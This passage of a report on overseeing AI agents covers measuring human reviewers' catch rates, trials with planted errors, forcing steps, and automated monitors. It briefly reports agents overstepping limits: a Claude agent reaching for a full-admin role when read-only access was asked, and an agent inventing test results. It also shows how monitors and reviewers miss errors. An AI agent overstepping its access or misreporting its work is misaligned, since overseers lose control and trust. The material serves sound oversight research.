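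The approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, reviewers who caught everything and reviewers who caught nothing both approved 97%. Agreement with a monitor is no better a measure. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, Campagner et al. (2026) found that decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81% of the time, but the appropriateness of that reliance varied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right.

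Sixteen of the 22 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which is more useful but can still mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), so the gain is of little help to a reviewer whose main worry is an error like the deleted backup script.

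Short reviews can mean that a display is clear or that people have stopped checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI draft. One spends 34 minutes and fixes two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft, spends six minutes and leaves both in. In Lijo's mathematical model, people who underestimate an AI's error rate spend no more time than people who know it and miss at least as many errors. In one example, someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted.

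Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test did not include people, though the mechanism is plausible for them too.

Review time becomes useful when it is reported beside the errors that get through. Lijo combines the two in a break-even cost:

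break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors missed per task

If a new display saves reviewers 18 minutes per task but they miss three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each additional missed error. The display is worth adopting only if a missed error takes less than ten hours to fix.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose reviewers with the first display stop 40% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. With the second, they stop 25% of bad actions and 4% of good ones. The second display might have made them worse at recognising bad actions, or just more reluctant to stop anything.

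Signal detection theory, introduced earlier for rare targets, separates these possibilities. It assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad actions seem more suspicious than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer stops any action whose suspiciousness exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

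d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is about −1.28 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer stops good and bad actions equally often. The reviewer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards stopping if it is negative.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
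|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First display** | 40% | 10% | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 | (0.25 + 1.28) / 2 = 0.77 |
| **Second display** | 25% | 4% | −0.67 + 1.75 = 1.08 | (0.67 + 1.75) / 2 = 1.21 |

Sensitivity (d′) is almost the same, so by this calculation the second display has made reviewers more willing to approve actions without changing how well they can tell good ones from bad. The company could perhaps correct this by asking reviewers to stop more actions. If d′ had fallen, reviewers would need better evidence, and asking them to be stricter would mostly produce false alarms.

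Out of 1,000 actions, ten of them bad, reviewers with the first display would on average stop 1.5 more bad actions and about 59 more good ones than reviewers with the second. The first display is better only if missing a bad action does more than about 40 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection as a framework for human oversight of AI, and researchers have since applied it to AI overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, describes two opposite ways a longer trace could affect an AI overseer. The trace could be so convincing that errors become harder to recognise, which would lower d′. Or its many claims could give the overseer more to doubt, which would lower c and produce more false alarms. Both possibilities are worth testing in people.

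### Why d′ can be wrong

The formula for d′ assumes that bad actions vary as much as good ones in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for airport security. They had 31 professional screeners inspect X-ray images and, for part of the test, told them to call bags suspicious more readily than usual. The instruction should have changed only the criterion, but d′ fell too.

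One possible reason is that some weapons are obvious and others are very hard to see, so bags with weapons vary more than bags without them. Bad actions by agents probably vary at least as much, because almost anyone would stop a command that wipes a live database, and few would stop the deletion of the backup script. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating a measure that allows for unequal variation:

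d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The number s is the spread among good cases divided by the spread among bad ones. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. For X-ray images, researchers have estimated s at 0.5 to 0.6.

If s is 0.6, d_a is 0.63 for the first display and 0.46 for the second. If reviewers had kept the first display's sensitivity when their false alarm rate fell to 4%, they should still have caught about 30% of bad actions, but they caught only 25%. The second display would then have made them worse at telling good actions from bad, as well as more willing to approve. The same four percentages fit both conclusions, and nobody has yet estimated s for the review of agents.

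Instead of guessing s, researchers can estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision, as Sterchi and colleagues asked 124 screeners in a second experiment. If reviewers rate each action on a five-point scale from "certainly safe" to "certainly harmful", researchers can calculate a catch rate and a false alarm rate for each of the four possible cutoffs between approving and stopping an action. The four pairs trace a curve that shows how the rates trade off, and researchers can use this curve to estimate s.

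A reviewer who catches none or all of the planted errors has no finite d′, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses this fix. Someone who catches none of five planted errors then gets a catch rate of 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. With so few errors per person, the fix strongly affects d′, so it is better to analyse all the reviewers together than to calculate a d′ for each and average them.

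### Following the score in the right cases

Sensitivity and criterion describe the reviewer's final decisions, but they don't show how a trust score affected them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this by asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

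relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

For example, a developer might first think that the backup script is safe to delete, then see a correct warning from the monitor. If the developer stops the deletion, relative AI reliance rises. If the developer instead suspects from the start that the deletion is unsafe, and stops it even though the monitor wrongly marks it as safe, relative self-reliance rises.

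Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They chose the reviews so that the AI would be wrong half the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39% for this group and 30% for the others, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69% and 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlighted words may therefore have helped people accept good advice without making them more likely to accept bad advice, though the data are also consistent with a fall in relative self-reliance of up to about ten percentage points.

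Other explanations involve a clearer trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations without them, but lower relative self-reliance. Combining the two rates into one number could hide this trade-off.

These measures have a serious gap for agents because they leave out every case in which the person's first judgement agrees with the advice. If the developer wrongly thinks the deletion is safe and the monitor also rates it as safe, neither rate counts the mistake. Most of the worst errors probably get through this way. A trial that used only these measures would miss the omission errors made by the students in Skitka's study.

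Asking for a first judgement might also make people think harder than they would at work, where they usually see the score and the action together. One experiment suggests that this may not matter much. Fogliato and colleagues asked some people to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested, then showed them an algorithm's prediction. Others saw the algorithm's prediction straight away. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

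*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People don't know in advance whether the AI is right, so following a monitor that is right 95% of the time can be a good decision even when the monitor turns out to be wrong. The definition can also give contradictory results. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, but in the same experiments most of their losses often come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

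Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's first judgement and the AI's advice, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose a trial produces these results:

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **Reviewers alone or monitor alone, whichever is better (R₀)** | 80% |
| **Ideal decision-maker (R)** | 90% |
| **Ideal decision-maker who must follow the monitor as often as reviewers did (Rₘ)** | 89% |
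| **Actual reviewers with the monitor (B)** | 83% |

The distance between the ideal and the actual reviewers then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = (90 − 89) / (90 − 80) = 0.1

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = (89 − 83) / (90 − 80) = 0.6

These reviewers follow the monitor about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Warning them to trust it less would do little good.

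Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates that loss because it effectively gives the ideal decision-maker the answers, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version supports the same conclusion.

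A reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgements. A trial of a review interface can have the same problem. If the monitor catches everything that reviewers would catch, the trial can't show a benefit from human review, whichever display it tests.

### Reviewers' confidence

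A company also needs to know whether reviewers can tell when they might be wrong, since they are more likely to ask a colleague or look again if they have doubts. Schemmer and colleagues record how people's confidence changes when they see the advice:

change in confidence = confidence after the advice − confidence before it

They add this up over all the cases. An increase shows that the advice reassured people, but it doesn't show whether they deserved to be reassured. Two other calculations help with that:

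overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of decisions that were right

confidence gap = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

If reviewers are 90% sure on average and right 75% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points. The confidence gap between their right and wrong judgments shows whether they are less sure when they are wrong. People who reviewed web and coding agents were often about as sure when they missed an error as when they caught one, so a company can't assume that reviewers will ask for help when they need it.

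### Setting up the trial

The trial can reuse the basic design of the proposed experiment on a dashboard's appearance. Both displays show the same recorded traces, and each reviewer uses only one display. The researchers should assign displays at random, because reviewers who would choose the more detailed one may already be more careful. The researchers then replace some of the agent's good actions with bad ones and make sure that none of the bad actions can run.

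The trial should include some planted errors that the score flags and some that it misses, as well as some good actions that it flags and some that it does not.

| | Score marks it risky | Score marks it safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad action** | Tests whether reviewers act on a correct warning | Tests whether they find what the score missed |
| **Good action** | Tests whether they overrule a false alarm | Tests whether they leave good work alone |

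Suppose reviewers using display A catch 90% of the errors the monitor flags and 10% of those it doesn't, while reviewers using display B catch 70% and 40%. If researchers plant only flagged errors, A looks much better. If they plant equal numbers of each, reviewers catch 55% overall with B and 50% with A. The right mixture depends on the share of errors the monitor misses in real use, so reporting the two catch rates separately is safest.

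The trial can test calibrated trust more directly by making the monitor's reliability differ between kinds of action. In an earlier example, a monitor scored at 95% was 99% reliable for renaming files and 59% reliable for deleting them. Reviewers with calibrated trust would open a much larger share of the deletions than of the renamings, even though both have the same score. Researchers can compare the size of this difference across displays. A display that makes people check everything slightly more often would increase caution without improving calibration.

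Bad actions should be about as rare in the test as in real work, and test sessions should last about as long as real ones. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, yet according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance changes over that time. The researchers should therefore plant errors at random points in each session. If the errors appear mostly near the end, researchers can't tell whether reviewers miss them because they are tired or because those errors differ from the earlier ones.

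Reviewers also need a second task, such as answering messages or writing their own code, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with no other task caught nearly all the gauge failures. The researchers should measure performance on that task too, since a display might raise the catch rate only by taking so much attention that people neglect the rest of their job.

Who takes part also matters. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and in almost half, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. A novice may miss a bad deletion on any display because they don't know what the command does. If so, the displays could seem equally good in the trial even when they aren't.

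### How many planted errors?

The main cost comes from making bad actions rare. If the true catch rates for two displays are p₁ and p₂, and p is the average of the two, the number of planted errors needed for each display is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For catch rates of 40% and 30%, n is about 356.

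Detecting a difference on unflagged errors alone would require 356 such errors with each display. If one action in 100 is bad, reviewers would have to judge 35,600 actions per display, which would take nearly 300 hours at 30 seconds per action.

The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent, as it would be if each reviewer saw only one planted error. A careful person tends to catch several errors and a careless one to miss several, so repeated judgements by the same person provide less information. The usual correction is to multiply n by

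1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of planted errors each person sees and r is the correlation between one person's results. If each reviewer sees ten errors and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs about 676 judgements of planted errors per display, or 68 reviewers who each judge 1,000 actions. It also needs a good variety of errors, because some are much easier to catch than others.

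Existing experiments on agents are far smaller. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had 24 judgements of wrong answers for each display. If those judgements were independent, a study of that size would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30%, so finding no difference is very weak evidence that none exists. Larger effects are easier to detect. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online signal-detection experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the design of the display both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

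*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options for enforcing the EU's AI Act that range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. A company could tick both boxes even if its overseers miss most errors. Experiments measure what overseers catch, but they need specialists, their results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after the system changes. This last problem is severe for agents because a company may replace an agent's model before it has finished testing the old one.

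### Fake weapons at airports

A company with many reviewers can spread the test over several months by planting errors in their ordinary work. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it was fake. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

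In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many fake threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. Averaged over the four years, it took 125 per screener to reach 0.7.

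Judging individual reviewers takes more data. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took an average of 214 fake threats. If agent review is similar, a company that plants ten errors a month in each reviewer's queue would need almost two years to judge individuals that reliably. It could compare two displays much sooner by pooling its reviewers' results.

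Scores on fake threats also help predict real performance. The airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the same screeners' scores on fake threats. A screener whose catch rate for fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fake threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fake threats, and the results suggest that about a third of such images look unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object or was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Planted errors in an agent's work could also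 look unrealistic. A command to wipe the customer database would stand out in a routine cleanup of a repository, and reviewers who caught it might still miss the backup script.

Companies can make planted errors more realistic by copying real agent mistakes and checking whether experienced reviewers can tell the copies from the originals. Companies also need to keep replacing the planted errors. The airport's catch rate for fake threats rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

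The airport system also didn't record false alarms properly, because screeners reject bags for ordinary reasons too, such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate sensitivity or criterion, and a screener who reported every second bag might have looked excellent. Companies can avoid this problem by recording false alarms properly in their own tests.

### Planted errors in an AI's judgements

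In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) also measured false alarms. Their AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

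The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. By the formulas above, d′ is 1.13 and c is 0.72, so they could partly tell errors from correct scores but leaned towards agreeing. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a trial's catch rate depends heavily on the size of its planted errors. On the full five-level agreement scale, the experts rated a randomly chosen planted error lower than a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time.

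Experts seldom changed their own ratings. They changed 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without changing their rating. Keeping a rating isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert who has already given the right rating should keep it when the AI's is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues would count that as correct self-reliance.

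Noticing an AI agent's bad action does no good unless the reviewer stops it, so a trial should record both what reviewers think of an action and what they do about it. This separates reviewers who don't notice errors from those who notice them and approve anyway, and the two groups need different remedies.

*EduPanel* also shows how hard it is to plant good errors. The researchers altered 34 scores but had to discard eight, for example because the experts disagreed on the right score or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. That was reasonable, but it left errors that people could verify from the screen. All 12 experts initially accepted a real mistake in one video, about when cells copy their DNA, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The deletion of the backup script is more like that mistake, since the evidence is on a server that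 the reviewer's screen doesn't show. A trial should include some errors of this kind, even if almost everyone misses them on both displays.

### Reviewers who know about the test

The airport's screeners knew that their performance was being measured with fake threats, which may have made them more careful. A company that plants errors in its employees' work should also tell them, though it needn't say when. Knowing this may make their catch rates too high, but the difference in catch rates between two displays can still be informative because both groups know the same thing. The comparison is less reliable if planted errors look more artificial on one display than on the other.

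Immediate feedback is riskier. Buser and colleagues note that when the airport's system says that a suspicious bag contains no fake threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A developer who has learned that alarming commands usually turn out to be tests could make a similar mistake. Researchers can avoid this by saying nothing about individual errors until the trial ends.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. The airport added fake threats to 2.9% of images, and Dong and colleagues originally altered 28% of the AI's scores. People report rare targets less readily, so reviewers may stop more actions during a trial than they will afterwards. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.03 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) would catch 70% of bad actions, with a false alarm rate of 30%. If bad actions become rare and c rises to 0.77 while d′ stays the same, the reviewer would catch 40%,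 with a false alarm rate of 10%. A short trial with many errors could therefore produce a catch rate of 70% for a display with which reviewers catch only 40% of bad actions in normal use.

Companies that can't run hundreds of hours of realistic review could split the test into two experiments. A short experiment with frequent errors and graded ratings would estimate how well reviewers can tell good actions from bad ones with each display. A longer experiment with rare errors would then measure how willing they are to approve actions. This second experiment could test only the better display and would need fewer planted errors, because estimating one catch rate to within ten percentage points takes only about 90 independent judgements.

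## Changes that could keep reviewers checking

An interface could ask the developer whether the backup script is safe to delete before it reveals the monitor's opinion. It could also show only the evidence, or ask for approval much less often. Researchers have tested several changes like these, mostly on people who get advice about one decision at a time. Some help people catch more wrong advice, but people still miss a lot of it. Some companies would therefore rather limit what agents can do or leave the checking to an automated monitor.

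### Judging before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can continue, such as a checklist in medicine or aviation. An interface for reviewing agents might hide the monitor's rating until the developer has recorded their own judgment. The developer then has an independent view to compare with the rating, which should reduce anchoring.

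Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

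| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 49% | 42% |
| **Suggestion shown immediately** | 8% | 56% |
| **Forcing step first** | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong suggestions. They also reduced the share of people who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy barely changed, and the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

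The forcing steps made people reject more advice, both correct and wrong, but especially wrong advice. A rough signal detection calculation from rounded averages suggests that people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) and more inclined to reject advice overall (the criterion moved towards rejecting).

People found the system more complex when it included a forcing step. A 30-second delay at each of 60 prompts would also add half an hour to an agent review. The three steps worked about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

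Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse.

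Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on plans, which is closer to agent review. Their 214 participants used an AI that wrote a plan and then a draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. After participants had looked at the plan and draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither.

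People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions.

The researchers also ran a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. It ranked the groups in reverse order, with the assumptions group least accurate. In the unadjusted results, people had judged faulty drafts less accurately than sound ones, but the model showed the opposite. An error in the model that counted right answers as wrong would explain both reversals. If there was such an error, the questions about assumptions did help, but the experiment is weak evidence until someone checks whether there was.

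The questions did at least change where people looked. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four started with the plan, and the questions often led the others to inspect steps they had skipped. One person complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

The order in which people see information can matter even without a forcing question. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When a summary came afterwards, people often didn't revise their opinion. An interface could therefore show the diff before the agent's summary, which would take no extra work to build but would take longer to read.

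All of these steps depend on people being able to reach a better answer on their own. For the meals that the AI got wrong, nearly half of the people working without it found the right ingredient. A developer who doesn't know about the server would probably decide that the backup script is unused before seeing any advice, and the monitor's agreement would then confirm the mistake. A forcing step also can't help with a deletion that never triggers a prompt.

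### Evidence or doubt in place of a verdict

A display can leave out the verdict and show only the evidence. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, this helped raters without making them follow wrong verdicts. But more information doesn't always help. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, and people rejected 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad.

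*AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that designers should try to make checks quicker instead of adding text.

Lijo's mathematical model gives a reason to expect large benefits from quicker checks. It describes someone who checks for exactly as long as is worthwhile. The share of tasks in which an error gets through is then

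κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the cost of an error that gets through, and R is the cost of fixing one that the person finds. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, errors get through in about 0.85% of tasks. Halving the time it takes to find an error halves that share to 0.42%.

The agent's error rate doesn't appear in the formula. As long as that rate is above 0.85%, people spend less time checking a more accurate agent, but the same share of its errors gets through. This result follows from Lijo's assumptions about how people search. It has not yet been tested on people, who may not check for the ideal length of time.

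In the repository, reviewers might check more quickly with a button that lists every program and scheduled job that runs the script. To be useful, the button would have to search the server as well as the repository, so someone would have to connect the tool to the server and give it access.

There is less evidence that showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of their immediate display that also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it. The fact-checkers also followed the AI's verdicts too often when its confidence was barely above 50%.

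### Seeing the automation fail

Reliable automation gives people few chances to learn that it can be wrong, so a company could let them experience failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail.

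People who had experienced failures checked more of the relevant information before they accepted a diagnosis, but many still didn't check everything they should have. Those who later accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The experiment is good evidence that the training increases checking, but it was too small to show how many more errors people would catch.

In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found more hidden defects after seeing how their first three programs had turned out, although practice may also explain this. Students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid after an explanation of automation errors, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

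Training takes reviewers away from their work, and its effect probably fades as they go back to approving good actions. The effect may also be limited to the kinds of failure they have seen. A developer who has caught an agent inventing test results might check the next test report carefully but still accept, without checking, an agent's claim that a file is unused.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the company could give them a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance reviews.

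### Fewer and weightier prompts

Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions gives them more time for each one. It can also make each prompt more likely to concern a real problem. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, and a monitor flagged 209 actions, including 9 of the harmful ones. If a missed harm and a wrong refusal are equally bad, a reviewer who sees every action should refuse one only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. For a reviewer who sees only the flagged actions, the threshold falls to about 22 times, so reviewers who adapt would refuse on much weaker suspicion.

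Showing people fewer prompts clearly saves time, but there is no good evidence yet that they judge the remaining ones better. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not stop a larger share of the bad actions that reached them, although bad actions were already common for everyone.

Users who decide for themselves which prompts to drop may remove important ones along with trivial ones. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is practically the same as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to its monitor instead.

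Another option, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is to group related actions so that people can judge them together. The developer would then review one finished piece of work instead of 14 separate deletions, but could easily approve a bad deletion in a batch of good ones. The tool might show a more prominent prompt for files that something outside the repository could depend on, if it can recognise them.

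### Rotation and accountability

Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. On long watches, a half-hour break could restore people's performance. These changes would probably help less with approval prompts, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. A reviewer who rotates in may also know less about the work, which matters when the danger is a server that only some of the team have heard of.

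Accountability should make people check more because they would bear more of the loss, but financial incentives have had only limited effects in experiments. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people withheld judgement in 35% of responses without AI advice, but only 1% with it. Monetary stakes raised the rate with advice to 7%. Stakes also made people with advice more likely to answer correctly, but they still withheld judgement far less often than people without it. Higher pay also didn't stop the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study from following wrong verdicts.

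Accountability can also distort decisions. If a company blames reviewers for every harmful action they approve but never for a needless refusal, reviewers can protect themselves by refusing almost anything unfamiliar. This would raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest two changes to avoid some of this complacency. The first is to drop targets that reward people for approving a lot of work. The second is to have an agent's output approved by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. That rules out a developer who runs a coding agent to meet a deadline, but a separate review takes another person's time.

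### What the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the rule wouldn't normally cover an agent that tidies a repository.

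Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias, and Skitka's students did no better when told to verify every instruction. A company that showed its overseers a slide about automation bias might formally satisfy that part of the article without helping them catch more errors.

Article 14's other requirements are more promising because they concern what people are able to do. An overseer can interpret an output correctly only if the system provides something to check it against. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person didn't help in Skitka's simulator, but those pairs worked together and one partner had other duties, so two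 people who judge separately might do better.

The Act originally made Article 14 apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When a company must comply therefore depends on which timetable is in force for its kind of system.

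### Redesign the interface and protect skills

There are three main positions on who should do the checking. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people in charge and change their working conditions. Developers would build forcing steps and better displays, and organisations that use agents would schedule breaks and have staff regularly do their old tasks without AI.

They have another reason to worry about careless approvals. Companies may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later agents on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewers even less careful. This risk is plausible, but they do not measure it.

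Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it works. Another is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary but point out that no display can fix a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of relevant expertise.

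The emphasis on skill has good support. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores partly because they had learned to make the decisions before the tool existed, and skilled programmers fixed more hidden defects than beginners. The evidence for particular remedies is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues tested none of the remedies on their list. They expect to need several together, and the time each one takes would add up. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who had a forcing step still accepted the AI's wrong ingredient almost half the time.

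### Give routine checks to a monitor

Anthropic argues that a monitor should handle routine actions, but that people should still review high-stakes changes to the systems a company's customers depend on. Its main evidence is the study in which the monitor blocked 89% of dangerous commands and testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic also describes a case from its own work. A Claude agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the monitor detected the mismatch.

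Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although those who chose it may have been more productive anyway.

It can be hard to decide which actions are high stakes. Deleting the backup script looks routine, so the developer may not realise that a person should review it, and the monitor may not flag it.

People may also grow complacent about the monitor. For the commands in Anthropic's study, this would hardly matter. Even if people stopped checking completely, the monitor alone would stop far more of them than the testers did. But suppose that for some other kind of action the monitor catches only 10% of errors, while reviewers without a monitor catch 50%. If having the monitor makes reviewers so relaxed that they catch only 20% of what it lets through, the two together catch

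0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%

and the company would have been better off without it. An average over all kinds of action could hide this completely.

After seeing examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR concluded in October 2026 that the company's monitoring of its models was probably weaker than public evidence suggested.

### AI reviewers are suggestible too

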